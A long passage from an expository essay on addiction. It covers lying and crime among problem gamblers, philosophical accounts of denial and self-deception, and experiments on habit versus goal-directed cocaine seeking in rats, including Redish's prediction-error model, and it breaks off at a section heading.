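Turner and colleagues looked at the old criterion among 676 offenders in Ontario prisons. About 50 of them had at least five of the ten signs that the manual then listed. Of these, 44% said they had committed illegal acts to finance their gambling within a year, compared with 25% in an earlier study of a clinical sample, and 82% had lied to conceal their gambling. At least 38% had therefore lied about gambling but did not report committing a crime to pay for it. They were already in prison, so unfamiliarity with crime is unlikely to have held them back.

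Among 161 milder gamblers in the same prisons, who had one to four signs, half had chased their losses but only 10% had lied to hide their gambling. Weinstock and Rash describe lying as an early sign, but it evidently wasn't one here. Perhaps these men had nobody at home who would have minded. Most of these convicted criminals didn't lie about their gambling, which suggests that people need a reason to lie about it as well as a willingness to do so.

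Outside prison, Mestre-Bach, Steward and colleagues (2018), in *Gambling and Impulsivity Traits*, interviewed 382 people seeking treatment for gambling disorder at a hospital in Barcelona. Of these, 103 (26.9%) had committed crimes related to their gambling, most often petty theft. Earlier studies had found rates between 14% and 30%. The figures are presumably too low, because they depend on patients confessing to a psychologist, but they are far below the share who lie about gambling. Most people who hide a gambling problem probably never commit a crime to fund it.

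Those who do are often breaking the law for the first time. In the earlier research that Mestre-Bach and colleagues review, people with gambling disorder usually had no criminal record and no history of breaking rules before the gambling became a problem. They stole in desperation, to cover their losses or sometimes to pay for more gambling. Many felt remorse early on and said they meant to return the money. The accountant who has lost £30,000 might move £2,000 out of a client's account, intending to replace it after the weekend's matches, and think of this as borrowing.

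An embezzler's clean record is weaker evidence of earlier honesty than it seems. Employers don't usually let someone with a fraud conviction manage the accounts, so nearly everyone in a position to embezzle has a clean record, whatever their character. Someone with no convictions may also have fiddled expenses for years without getting caught. The pattern of first offences is therefore consistent with gambling causing the stealing, but establishing this would take information about people's earlier honesty, not only their earlier convictions.

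Mestre-Bach and colleagues also describe a change over time that counts against the dishonesty staying confined to the addiction. As the disorder becomes established and the debts grow, gamblers find it harder to act on their moral principles, and their remorse fades. If so, a person who began by lying only to protect her gambling could end up with weaker scruples about lying and stealing in general. Or she may have kept her other scruples and merely got used to this one exception. We can't tell which from her remorse about thefts that paid for gambling, because it would fade in either case.

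Theft and lying don't always spread together. The daily heroin users in Harlem broke the law far more often than most embezzlers do, but they could still be frank with researchers when it was safe.

### People who were dishonest before

Some people with addictions lie about everything, and a few probably always did. Antisocial personality disorder is a lasting pattern of disregard for other people that often includes deceit for personal gain. A man with this disorder might steal from his employer whether or not he gambled, and if he took up gambling, his family could easily blame it for all his dishonesty.

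Lying, cheating and callousness seem to be more common among people who gamble heavily. Hedrih (2022), in *New study explores the psychological mechanisms linking gambling to psychopathy*, describes an online survey of university students who gambled. Students prone to these behaviors were much more likely to have gambling problems and much less likely to use strategies that limit the harm. A single survey can't show whether dishonest students are drawn into heavier gambling or whether gambling problems lead students to lie more.

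Violent crime can help show whether gamblers' wrongdoing is confined to the addiction, because it usually doesn't help pay for gambling. If the drive to gamble were the only cause of gamblers' crimes, they should steal more than other people but not be more violent. *Cheating and Stealing to Finance Gambling* cites a Danish survey in which problem gamblers were more likely than others to have a criminal record for property crime, violence and drug offences. But Mestre-Bach and colleagues say that gambling patients don't usually show a tendency to violence.

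Problem gamblers can have a higher rate of violence than other people even if gambling makes none of them violent, because a minority may account for most of the violence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of ordinary people and 20% of people with strong antisocial traits have a conviction for violence. If 3% of the population has such traits, about 2.5% of the population will have a conviction. If 15% of problem gamblers have them, the figure for problem gamblers will be 4.7%, nearly twice as high, although the other 85% are no more violent than ordinary people. The same arithmetic applies to lying. A survey could find that people with addictions lie more about unrelated matters simply because habitual liars are more likely to become addicted.

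Impulsivity could also explain part of the spread. In Barcelona, the patients who had broken the law scored higher on urgency, a tendency to act rashly when feeling very good or very bad, and were less inclined to think ahead. This doesn't fit a calm embezzler very well. Perhaps many gamblers who steal do it on a bad night and think about how to hide it afterwards. But the questionnaire covered the previous six months, when many patients were already gambling heavily and in debt. Debt and lack of sleep may well make someone act more rashly than he used to, so high scores at the start of treatment don't show that he was impulsive before he gambled.

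The patients with a history of crime also had larger debts and a more severe disorder, which fits the view that people steal when the gambling gets bad enough. But *Illegal behaviors as a consequence of gambling disorder* reports no difference in severity between people with and without gambling-related illegal behaviour. Differences between the samples may explain the conflicting results. The Barcelona hospital takes very complex cases, some from prison health services, while the other study's participants went on to join clinical trials, which may attract a narrower range of patients.

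The same trials found that people who had broken the law responded to treatment as well as people who hadn't. This mildly supports the view that the crimes came from the gambling, since a lifelong antisocial pattern would probably make treatment harder. But responding to treatment means gambling less, and someone can stop gambling and go on lying. A better study would follow people from adolescence, before most of them had gambled, and record ordinary dishonesty such as cheating in exams. It would then check whether any later increase faded once they had stopped gambling and paid their debts. If gambling caused the increase, most of it should fade, leaving only the dishonesty that was there before they gambled.

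### What "narrow" can describe

The dishonesty is often not narrow in the topics people lie about. The accountant first lied about betting, then about a boiler. If she takes money from a client, she will have to falsify the client's books, and she will no longer be honest at work, which had seemed the clearest example of her honesty elsewhere. Money makes this spread likely because it can come from almost anywhere. A salary, a client's account and a mother's savings can all pay for the next bet, and each can require its own lies.

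This suggests that how far the dishonesty spreads should depend on how much the addiction costs. A man who drinks £8 of cheap vodka a day may need to lie about little besides vodka, while a man on the same salary who loses £200 a day gambling will soon have to lie about money to nearly everyone. If dishonesty spread no further in expensive addictions than in cheap ones among otherwise similar people, that would count against the explanation from money, but nobody seems to have made this comparison.

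"Narrow" describes the final aim better than it describes the lies. Whatever the accountant's lies are about, all of them would help her keep gambling. Much of the evidence fits this reading: people often tell the truth about drug use when it is safe to do so, gamblers' crimes mostly bring in money, and many of the gamblers who commit crimes had no previous record. This evidence is all indirect, though, and the reading applies more to the drive than to the whole person, who also lies out of shame or to avoid punishment.

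Some people were habitually dishonest before they ever gambled or took a drug. They lie about many subjects and for many purposes, so their dishonesty is not confined to the addiction, which has only given them one more thing to lie about and one more reason to lie. Nobody knows how large this group is, but it is probably a minority among gamblers in treatment, if most of them really did keep to the rules beforehand.

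If the narrow-aim reading is right, the accountant will lie about a die roll more than other people do when the prize is £1 in cash, but no more than they do when the prize is something she can't bet. If she lied just as readily for a prize she couldn't bet, her dishonesty would have spread beyond what helps her gamble.

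## Denial, when the person deceives themselves

A man who has hidden a bottle of vodka in the garage tells his wife, "I have not been drinking." His brother says, "I can stop drinking whenever I like." Their neighbour tells her doctor she had 14 drinks last week, when she had 22. All three statements may be false, but only the man with the bottle clearly knows his is false and is therefore lying. If most false statements about addiction are like the other two, families and researchers have been mistaking errors for lies.

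### Knowing that the drinking does the damage

False belief may explain why people carry on using drugs, as well as what they say about it. Drug use can damage people's health and lose them their jobs and families, and people usually avoid what they know will harm them if they can. In *Denial in Addiction*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2016) asks why, then, they carry on. She thinks the standard explanation, compulsion, is often wrong, because many people with addictions cut down or stop when they have a good enough reason. If they can stop, something else must explain why they keep using drugs despite the harm.

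She answers that continuing to use the drug is puzzling only if the person knows that it is causing the harm. Nobody wonders why people smoked before researchers discovered that smoking causes disease.

People can't find out by introspection that alcohol is damaging them. They have to trust medical research and accept that its averages apply to them, or stop drinking and see what improves. Pickard discusses someone whose drinking is helping to ruin a marriage, and who drinks partly because the marriage is unhappy. Suppose he stops for three weeks. His wife is still angry, he sleeps badly, and he has nothing to take his mind off either. He could reasonably conclude that drink wasn't the problem.

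He also has a motive to conclude this. Pickard describes denial as failing to believe something because believing it would be painful, despite evidence that would ordinarily be enough. One test of whether evidence is "ordinarily" enough is whether it would convince most impartial people who reason about as well as he does. He may reject the conclusion, insist that it is too early to say, or avoid thinking about it. The pain comes partly from fear and shame about the harm, and partly from knowing that if drink is ruining his marriage he ought to give it up, which he badly wants not to do. As long as he doesn't believe in the harm, it gives him no reason to stop.

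Pickard suggests several ways this could happen. Some are ordinary biases. Most people think they are better than average, and a drinker who thinks so may accept that alcohol causes cirrhosis while expecting to be an exception. Wanting something to be true makes this worse, because people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. Severely addicted people may also have impaired insight. In studies that Pickard cites, a brain region involved in processing personally relevant information responded more than usual to drug cues and less to errors and risks. She compares people with this impairment to someone hard of hearing in a noisy restaurant, and people in denial to a cancer patient who refuses to believe the prognosis. Motivated denial should mainly concern the drug and anything that would require giving it up. People with impaired insight should misjudge other risks too,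 because the impairment appeared across a range of laboratory tasks.

Some of the people Pickard quotes seem to have known the truth and avoided it. One man drank two and a half weeks after a haemorrhage in his oesophagus, having persuaded himself that scar tissue is stronger than normal tissue. He had brought home photographs of the injury "to remind myself". Pickard thinks he used them to support his belief in a "super esophagus" because he half knew better. The photographs seem more like a warning he gave himself and then ignored, but either way he had some idea of the danger. Another person recalled ignoring rock stars' warnings about drugs at eight or nine, before trying any. Addiction can't have caused that denial, although an early wish to take drugs might have.

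Denial doesn't explain every case. One of the eleven criteria for a substance use disorder is continued use despite knowing about the harm, so some people evidently do know. Pickard accepts this and claims only that denial is central in many cases. Some people know about the harm but give it little weight because it is years away, or don't value themselves enough for it to matter. Schuur, a philosopher who extends Pickard's argument, adds that people may not know how good life without the drug could be.

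Pickard leaves open how far her argument applies to gambling, where losses appear on a screen and are harder to deny than liver damage.

### Changing one's mind in a pub

People can also come to believe that they should have a drink without wanting to deceive themselves. The philosopher Neil Levy (2018) proposes in *Addiction* that this happens to people who have sincerely given up and then lapse. He points out that many lapses take hours or days of preparation, which can include finding money and inventing a cover story for work or family. An irresistible urge or a habit doesn't explain so much planning very well. The planning makes more sense if the person has come to believe that using the drug is best on this occasion.

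Suppose a woman who gave up drinking in January meets an old drinking companion in June. On Levy's account, the brain's dopamine system signals when things are turning out better than expected. Her friend's face has come before a drink so often that seeing it sets off this signal. She doesn't know this, and thinks only that an evening together would be fun. The friend takes her to their old pub, where there are more reminders, and by nine o'clock she believes that one drink would be right tonight because the day has been so stressful. Levy calls this kind of route a "garden path". The next morning she may believe again that she should never drink. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* describes this as an oscillation between conflicting judgements, and Levy now calls the idea the belief oscillation hypothesis.

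On this view, she was telling the truth when she said in May that she had given up for good. But if she texts her husband from the pub that she is working late, she is lying, because she still knows where she is even though she has changed her mind about drinking.

The brain evidence for the hypothesis is unsettled, as Levy acknowledges. Drugs may trigger the dopamine signal every time someone takes them, which would keep that part of the brain from learning their real value. However, recent work has found that drug cues produce about as large a response as other cues. If the system is working normally, an addicted person's change of mind is ordinary weakness of will. Motivated reasoning is also hard to rule out. Levy allows that people easily deceive themselves about whether an exception to their resolution applies, and someone already sitting in a pub can easily count a stressful day as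 an exception. The hypothesis also doesn't fit a gambler who places a bet while still believing that she should stop. Levy himself says that people lapse for a variety of reasons.

### Believing that one can't stop

Levy (2003), in *Self-deception and responsibility for addiction*, argues that when people admit to an addiction, they usually swap one self-deception for another. They may go from "I can stop whenever I like" to "I can't stop", believing that they cannot resist their desire. Levy considers this belief false, but he blames them less for it because other people encourage it.

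In *Addiction and self-deception*, Walker (2010) replies that the two false beliefs differ in kind. A man who denies that he is addicted can't look honestly at his drinking, whereas one who believes he has lost control at least acknowledges what he does and can act on it, for example by keeping no alcohol in the house. This second belief, though false, may leave him with more self-control and more self-knowledge. Levy later defended a similar view in *'My Name is Joe and I'm an Alcoholic'* (2016). If people lose control of their behaviour by losing control of their beliefs, weighing up their reasons afresh each time is risky. Knowing about themselves from the outside, as a doctor might, could help more.

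In Vonasch (2017), by contrast, disbelief in free will went with higher drug use and fewer successful attempts to quit, and people with addictions used the belief that they had lost control self-servingly. The link with drug use and quitting is only a correlation, and people who have failed to quit five times have some reason to doubt that they can. Levy's charge of self-deception also seems too strong for many people with addictions. A woman who says "I can't have just one" may know nothing about irresistible desires and may only be describing what happened on her last forty evenings in a pub.

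People can also manufacture evidence about their own control. *Protesting too much* (McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec, 2011) uses "self-signalling" to mean trying to convince oneself that one has some desirable trait. Suppose a man decides not to drink from Monday to Wednesday, partly to see what he can learn about himself. If he succeeds, he concludes that he isn't addicted and has nothing to give up, so he drinks on Thursday. If he drinks on Tuesday, he concludes that his addiction is hopeless and there is no point in trying. Holton's *Addiction, Self-Signalling and the Deep Self* argues that apparent evidence for either conclusion is very easy to produce, and that the most effective solution is to avoid self-signalling altogether. The man's test is weak evidence either way, because three days without drink are easier when he expects to drink on the fourth, and one failure is a poor guide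 to the next attempt.

Self-signalling doesn't always convince the person doing it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, distinguish self-deceivers who fully believe their own statements from those who don't. They elicited self-deceptive judgements in a sorting task by offering money, and the amount of self-deception varied with the incentive. McKay and colleagues think self-signalling could explain why some self-deceptive statements seem ritualistic and why people often don't quite believe them. Someone who says every Friday that he can stop whenever he likes may be partly trying to persuade himself.

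### Asking people whether they deceive themselves

Researchers have tried to measure self-deception in patients by questionnaire. In *Self-deception as a mechanism for the maintenance of drug addiction*, Martínez-González, Vilar López and colleagues (2016) gave a 50-item inventory to 79 outpatients in Granada, mostly men, whose main problem was cocaine, alcohol or cannabis. The patients had been abstinent for 82 days on average, and by the test's norms they scored high on denial, selective memory, wishful thinking and blaming others.

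Patients who scored higher for self-deception had been abstinent for less time, but the correlation was weak (-0.27 among the 63 patients with data). The correlation was somewhat stronger for the denial scale (-0.38). Patients with higher scores also tended to have more craving and stronger beliefs about the drug, though only 30 patients completed the questionnaire on beliefs. Some of its statements are optimistic about control ("One day I will return to consuming in a controlled manner") and others are hopeless ("I cannot function without it"), rather like the two conclusions Holton describes.

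Martínez-González and colleagues conclude that reducing self-deception could help patients stay abstinent. Their data can't show this, because the days of abstinence they counted came before the questionnaire. People may see their drug use more clearly after a few months away from it. The study also had no comparison group of people without addictions.

A more basic problem is that the patients were reporting their own self-deception. Someone who deceives himself completely should deny it and score low, so a high score may come from a patient who has begun to notice it. The inventory also has scales for manipulating other people and for living a life of deceit, so a patient who knowingly lies to others and admits it could score highly on parts of it. It measures how far patients recognise themselves in descriptions of dishonesty and evasion, which could be useful in treatment, but it can't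 distinguish denial from lying.

A better measure would compare what people believe with what happens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this with ordinary participants in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*. Some took a test with answer hints printed below the questions, then predicted their scores on a second test without hints. They predicted higher scores than a control group but did no better. In a similar experiment, *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, clear bad news ended the overconfidence by the next test, while ambiguous bad news left some of it in place. If addiction works the same way, denial should last longest where the harm is hardest to trace, as in the unhappy marriage. Researchers could ask patients to predict how many days they will drink next month, pay them for accuracy, and compare the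 predictions with the results of alcohol tests.

### Telling denial from lying

Without such a study, the best test is whether the speaker acts as he would if he believed what he is saying. A man who believed that he had not been drinking would have no reason to hide a bottle from his wife. To hide it, he has to know that it is there, that it would give him away and that she would mind, so he is lying when he tells her that he has not been drinking.

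He would hide the bottle just as carefully if he were sure that vodka did him no harm and that his wife was fussing, so hiding it doesn't show that he knows what drinking does to his liver. Better evidence would be something he does in private that makes sense only if he is worried, such as reading about cirrhosis late at night. He can therefore lie about his drinking while being in denial about the harm. The denial may even make lying easier, since he can tell himself that he is only sparing her needless worry.

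His brother's claim that he can stop whenever he likes is harder to judge, partly because it may be true. Levy notes that most people with addictions do eventually give up, many of them without outside help. If the brother won't name a date for stopping, he may doubt that he can, or he may not want to. A better test would offer him something he wants more than drink. Suppose the brother's daughter will let him look after her children if he stays sober for a month. He agrees, starts drinking again on the fourth day, and a week later says again that he can stop whenever he likes. By then most impartial people would doubt the claim, so if he is sincere, he is probably in denial. If he tells his daughter that he is still sober, he is lying, whether or not he believes he can stop.

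The neighbour who reported 14 drinks instead of 22 may have forgotten some, or counted a large glass poured at home as one drink. She could make either mistake without any motive to report less. Her doctor could ask her to go through the week day by day. If she forgot, she will probably accept the higher figure when she sees the receipts. If she is in denial, she is more likely to argue with them, perhaps by saying that most of the wine was for guests. If she is lying, her figure will probably depend on who is asking, and she may tell the friend she drinks with that it was 22.

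By the same reasoning, when a greater penalty leads fewer people to admit to drug use, the additional denials are probably lies and not just lapses of memory. Beliefs about harm and control are harder to check, because the evidence is often unclear even to an honest person, and a urine test can't show what someone thinks the drug is doing to their marriage.

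## Habit, wanting and planning in drug seeking

A man buys vodka on Saturday and hides it in the garage because he knows his wife will be home all Sunday. Researchers disagree about what kind of motivation controls behaviour like this. Some think drug seeking turns into a habit. Others think the brain's system for wanting things becomes oversensitive to the drug, and still others think people with addictions choose the drug because they expect it to benefit them greatly.

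### Three accounts of what drives the seeking

The habit account comes mainly from the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins. In *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, Everitt (2014) describes a gradual change. People first seek a drug because they expect and want its effects. With repetition, places and objects associated with the drug start to trigger the seeking directly. In vulnerable people, the front of the brain then loses its ability to restrain the habit, and the seeking becomes compulsive.

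Everitt links this change to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions. In his group's experiments, blocking dopamine in the outer upper part (the dorsolateral striatum) reduced rats' cocaine seeking after long training but not early on. Blocking it in regions that matter early on had no effect later. The habit account therefore predicts that someone with a long addiction will repeat old routines even when those routines no longer work. If the man's wife starts parking in the garage, the account predicts that he will keep hiding bottles there. Everitt allows that goal-directed and habitual processes can run in parallel, so people with addictions could still plan on his account, but the planning would not come from the habit.

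In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) instead attribute the change to the dopamine system. They argue that repeated bouts of drug use make this system react more strongly to the drug and its cues in vulnerable people, and that this sensitisation can last for years. Dopamine produces what they call "wanting", a pull towards a reward that is distinct from the pleasure of having it. They based this distinction partly on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum. These rats never ate voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths.

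"Wanting" can also be unconscious. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Sensitised "wanting" makes people seek the drug harder, particularly after a cue, but it doesn't give them a way to get it. Robinson and Berridge expect people with addictions to invent new ways of getting drugs, because a strongly motivated person can use whatever planning ability they have. Some researchers doubt that their theory covers opioids, whose effects may depend less on dopamine. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does.

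The psychologist Lee Hogarth thinks that most drug seeking remains goal-directed. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020), he argues that people with addictions value the drug too highly, above all when they feel bad. More dependent people choose the drug more often and will pay more for it. Stress, low mood and withdrawal increase this preference, especially in people who have psychiatric symptoms or take the drug to cope. On this account, we should expect flexible planning, such as the man moving his bottles as soon as his wife starts using the garage, or buying more vodka before a weekend he is dreading.

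Hogarth's account and Robinson and Berridge's make similar predictions about planning, so evidence of planning doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ more clearly for someone who no longer expects pleasure or relief from the drug. If only expected value mattered, that person should lose interest, but sensitised "wanting" could keep them seeking it.

### Telling a habit from a plan

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making the result unwanted and checking whether the action continues. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (Halbout, Liu and Ostlund, 2016) describes the usual method, called an outcome devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, then eats as many of those pellets as it likes before being returned to the lever. If it now presses much less, it had been pressing because it wanted pellets, but if it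 presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit.

The lever delivers no pellets during this test, because a rat that could taste them might press less only because it had just learned that it no longer wanted them. A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the pellets as attractive as before but delivers them just as often when the rat doesn't press. A goal-directed rat should then press less, because pressing no longer earns it extra pellets.

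Cocaine is much harder to devalue than food. Everitt explains that a rat already full of cocaine is also stimulated, so its continued pressing is hard to interpret. Making a rat ill works poorly for a drug it never tastes, and free doses interfere with the test because each one acts for several minutes. Researchers have partly solved these problems, but the results are less certain for cocaine than for food.

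Robinson and Berridge also object to what researchers conclude from the test. A rat that keeps pressing for something it should no longer want has failed to act in a goal-directed way, but either habit or sensitised "wanting" could be the reason. They add that the dorsolateral striatum contributes to motivation as well as to habits, so activity there doesn't show which of the two is at work.

### A new puzzle every day

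In most experiments on drug seeking, a rat makes the same movement hundreds of times, which readily creates a habit. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, designed a task to prevent this. They wanted it to resemble the situation of someone who must find money and a dealer each day, citing Preble and Casey's heroin users in New York as an example.

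Male rats first learned to turn a wheel, press a lever and poke their noses into a hole to get banana-flavoured pellets. They then learned to press a separate "taking" lever for cocaine, which ran through a tube into a vein. Over the next four weeks, 34 rats worked through 20 puzzles, one a day. On the fifteenth day, for example, a rat had to press the puzzle lever exactly four times, wait for a tone, and turn the wheel twice. A fifth press or a poke in the hole sent it back to the beginning. Once the rat solved the puzzle, the taking lever came out for five minutes, and every press on it delivered cocaine. After 25 minutes without access, the rat could try the same puzzle again, up to ten times a day.

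The rats got better at the puzzles during each day, but even late in a session only about 45% of their responses were correct, and they started each day no better than the last. Even so, they worked faster as the weeks went on and the puzzles became more difficult.

Singer and colleagues tested the rats' motivation before and after these four weeks. In one test they reduced the dose every ten minutes, so a rat had to press more and more to get the same amount of cocaine. In another, each dose came with an electric shock to the feet, which grew stronger over the session. Afterwards they also counted how often the rats pressed when no cocaine was available. The three measures were how many times a rat would press for a given amount of cocaine, how strong a shock it would tolerate to get the drug, and how often it pressed when there was none. They classed a rat as addiction-prone if it came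 in the top third on at least two of these. Five of the 15 rats that completed every test met this standard.

| Measure, after the puzzle weeks | 5 addiction-prone rats | 10 other rats |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price paid for cocaine | Rose more | Rose |
| Strongest shock accepted | Rose | Did not rise |
| Speed of work on the puzzles | Rose | Did not rise |
| Amount taken when cocaine cost almost nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged |
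| Pressing for a light once paired with cocaine | Rose more | Rose |

The rats' preferred amount of cocaine stayed the same, but they became willing to work harder for it. Singer and colleagues, who include Robinson, tentatively read this as more "wanting" without more liking. They also stress that the two groups of rats didn't differ on these measures before the puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the groups by their final scores, and groups chosen that way tend to look more unusual at the end than at the beginning, partly through luck. However, they didn't use speed on the puzzles or response to the light to choose the groups, and how hard the rats would work for cocaine rose in both groups.

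The dopamine results also went against the habit account. The researchers injected a drug that blocks dopamine receptors into one of two parts of the striatum and gave the rats the fifteenth puzzle again. Eight rats received the drug in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a lower region associated with motivation and goal-directed seeking, and both doses reduced their efforts. Seven others received it in the dorsolateral striatum. Blocking dopamine there should have reduced the seeking if it had become a habit, but the lower dose increased the seeking and the higher dose had no effect.

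It is less clear that the rats were planning. A rat that had failed to solve a puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes got the taking lever with its next response, so it could get the lever by persisting, without solving the puzzle. Singer and colleagues never devalued the cocaine. When they devalued food for 12 other rats that had learned similar puzzles for pellets, those rats worked less. They also report that some of the cocaine rats nearly gave up when the tones stopped, and take this as evidence that the seeking depended on its consequences. But each tone was also a cue to move on to the next device, and removing that cue would interrupt a chain of habits too.

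Even with these doubts, the rats developed several signs of addiction even though no sequence of movements lasted long enough to become a well-practised routine. This is good evidence that addiction-like behaviour doesn't require habitual drug seeking. The study can't show whether the puzzles made the signs stronger or weaker, because it had no group that took cocaine on the same timetable without the puzzles. Taking the drug could also have become partly automatic. Singer and colleagues didn't test this, but they doubt it because the rats usually took four or five doses in the first minute and then stopped.

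### Where habits do appear

Other experiments have found habits, some of them very inflexible. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019) let 25 thirsty rats choose between water and cocaine, and all but one preferred water. The researchers then gave the rats as much water as they wanted before and during the sessions, which should have made cocaine the obvious choice. At first the rats kept choosing water, though about half the time they didn't drink it. They came to prefer cocaine only after several of these sessions.

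This result counts against Hogarth's view that habits rarely survive when animals have a choice and get what they choose. It also counts against the idea that habits explain addiction, because the habit in this experiment kept the rats away from cocaine. Whether a habit leads to more drug use depends on what the animal did while the habit was forming.

Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023) studied habits and punishment together in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*. They trained 54 rats to press a seeking lever, which gave access to a taking lever. For four days, a random third of the attempts brought a shock. Some rats cut back sharply, while others completed at least 65% of their usual number of attempts. Before and after those four days, the researchers gave the rats cocaine just before a session to see whether the rats would then seek less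 of it.

Among the males, both groups had seemed habitual before the shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had cut back were more sensitive to devaluation, while the ones that had kept going still seemed habitual. Among the females, the two groups already differed before the shocks. Across individual rats, resistance to punishment correlated only moderately with habitual seeking after the shocks (0.43 in females and 0.35 in males, the second not statistically significant). Habitual seeking before the shocks didn't predict resistance in either sex.

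Jones and colleagues conclude that the problem is habits that don't give way when they should, rather than habits as such. This seems reasonable, though they found a similar pattern in rats working for food, so it isn't specific to drugs. Everitt's worry about stimulation also applies here, because the cocaine meant to satisfy a rat may have made it press more. Some rats persisted despite punishment while remaining goal-directed, so persistence doesn't require a habit.

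Rats with similar training can also end up seeking cocaine in different ways. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, Veros, Timm and colleagues (2026) trained 32 male rats on a seeking lever and a taking lever, then made the taking lever deliver nothing for 13 days. A goal-directed rat should then press the seeking lever less, because it leads only to a taking lever that no longer delivers cocaine. Each rat's score was its number of seeking presses when the taking lever was useless, as a percentage of its number when the taking lever worked. A rat that went from 30 presses to 18 would score 60% and be classed as goal-directed, while one that went from 30 to 27 would score 90% and be classed as habitual.

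They classed 17 rats as goal-directed, 12 as habitual and three as intermediate. Six of the ten rats given six extra days of training were habitual, compared with six of the other 22. Longer training seems to favour habits, as Everitt would expect, but more than half the rats were still goal-directed after weeks of cocaine. Some of the rats classed as habitual may also have been goal-directed, because they may still have hoped for cocaine and so had a good reason to seek it. On the last day without cocaine, the habitual rats pressed the taking lever about 50 times on average and the goal-directed rats about 13 times, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

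Veros and colleagues also looked for the expected changes in the dorsolateral striatum. The strength of the connections they measured did not differ significantly between habitual and goal-directed rats. They found a possible difference in how the incoming nerve fibres release their signals, but that comparison included only four cells from one of the groups.

Past exposure to cocaine doesn't seem to prevent goal-directed choice in general. Halbout and colleagues injected 20 rats with cocaine daily for 15 days and ten others with salt water. About a month later, the rats learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate ones. After eating their fill of one flavour, all the groups favoured the lever for the other. The cocaine rats were, if anything, better at noticing when pressing no longer made a difference. But they had never worked for cocaine, so we can infer little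 from the experiment about how they would have sought it.

Researchers disagree partly about whether habitual and goal-directed decisions are separate categories at all. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* argues against a strict division, because the brain areas behind the two overlap considerably. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies in defence of the habit theory and notes that its critics accept that people with addictions have habits. The critics dispute how much those habits explain.

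### Redish's model of runaway value

In 2004 the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed a mathematical model of how a drug could keep gaining value however often someone took it. It builds on a standard theory of learning from reward. In that theory, a learner stores an estimate, V, of how good each situation is. After each step it compares the estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

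Here r is the reward just received, and V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose that pressing a lever brings food worth 10 and nothing of value follows. The learner's estimate of what a press is worth starts at 0, and it corrects half of its error each time. The first error is 10, so the estimate rises to 5. The second error is 5, so the estimate rises to 7.5. As the estimate approaches 10, the error shrinks towards zero and learning stops. Dopamine cells behave similarly. In the monkey experiments that *Disordered gambling* describes, the cells first fired when fruit juice arrived. Once a picture reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the picture instead.

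A drug such as cocaine raises dopamine chemically, even when the user fully expects it. Redish represented this with an extra term, D, and did not allow the error to fall below it:

δ = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D

(Redish's version also discounts the immediate reward for any delay, as *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* explains, but the example has no delay.) The table compares the food with a drug that has the same ordinary reward of 10 and a D of 4.

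| Use | Error with food | Value of food afterwards | Error with drug | Value of drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 4 | 16.5 |

From the third use onwards, the drug's error stays at 4 because it can't fall below D, so the drug's value rises by 2 with every use, without limit. If Redish had only added D to the error, without making it a minimum, the value would have levelled off at 14, like that of a slightly better food.

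Researchers can test this assumption with an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and a light then appears alongside it, an animal learns almost nothing about the light. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that the food is fully expected, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If cocaine always produces a positive error, blocking should fail when cocaine replaces food, and the light should become attractive too.

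Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first heard a tone with every dose, while the other had no signal. Both groups then had the tone and a light together. Later, the rats without the earlier tone training would press a lever just to turn on the light, but the rats with that training would not. The earlier training had blocked learning about the light, which Redish's model did not predict.

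The model also has trouble with punishment. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which presents a later model that allows for blocking, argues that earlier models make immediate punishment ineffective even for new users. For example, if a shock worth −50 came with the first dose, the ordinary error would be −40, but the learner would still register +4 and value the drug more. But real rats often cut back when shocked, as many did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

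Part of Redish's idea has held up better. *Disordered gambling* reports that dopamine cells in rats taking cocaine respond to both the cue and the drug, as he predicted, though results in humans have been less clear. Perhaps cocaine gives an extra dopamine signal each time, but the brain learns to discount some of it. The model also doesn't explain gambling, since a bet puts no drug into the brain.

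Even if the model were right, it would explain how much someone values the drug, but not how they plan to get it. A learner of this kind stores values for situations it has already been in. It can return to a garage where it has often found vodka, but it has no stored value for a hiding place it has never used. To choose one, it would need to predict what would happen there.

### Where a new alibi comes from

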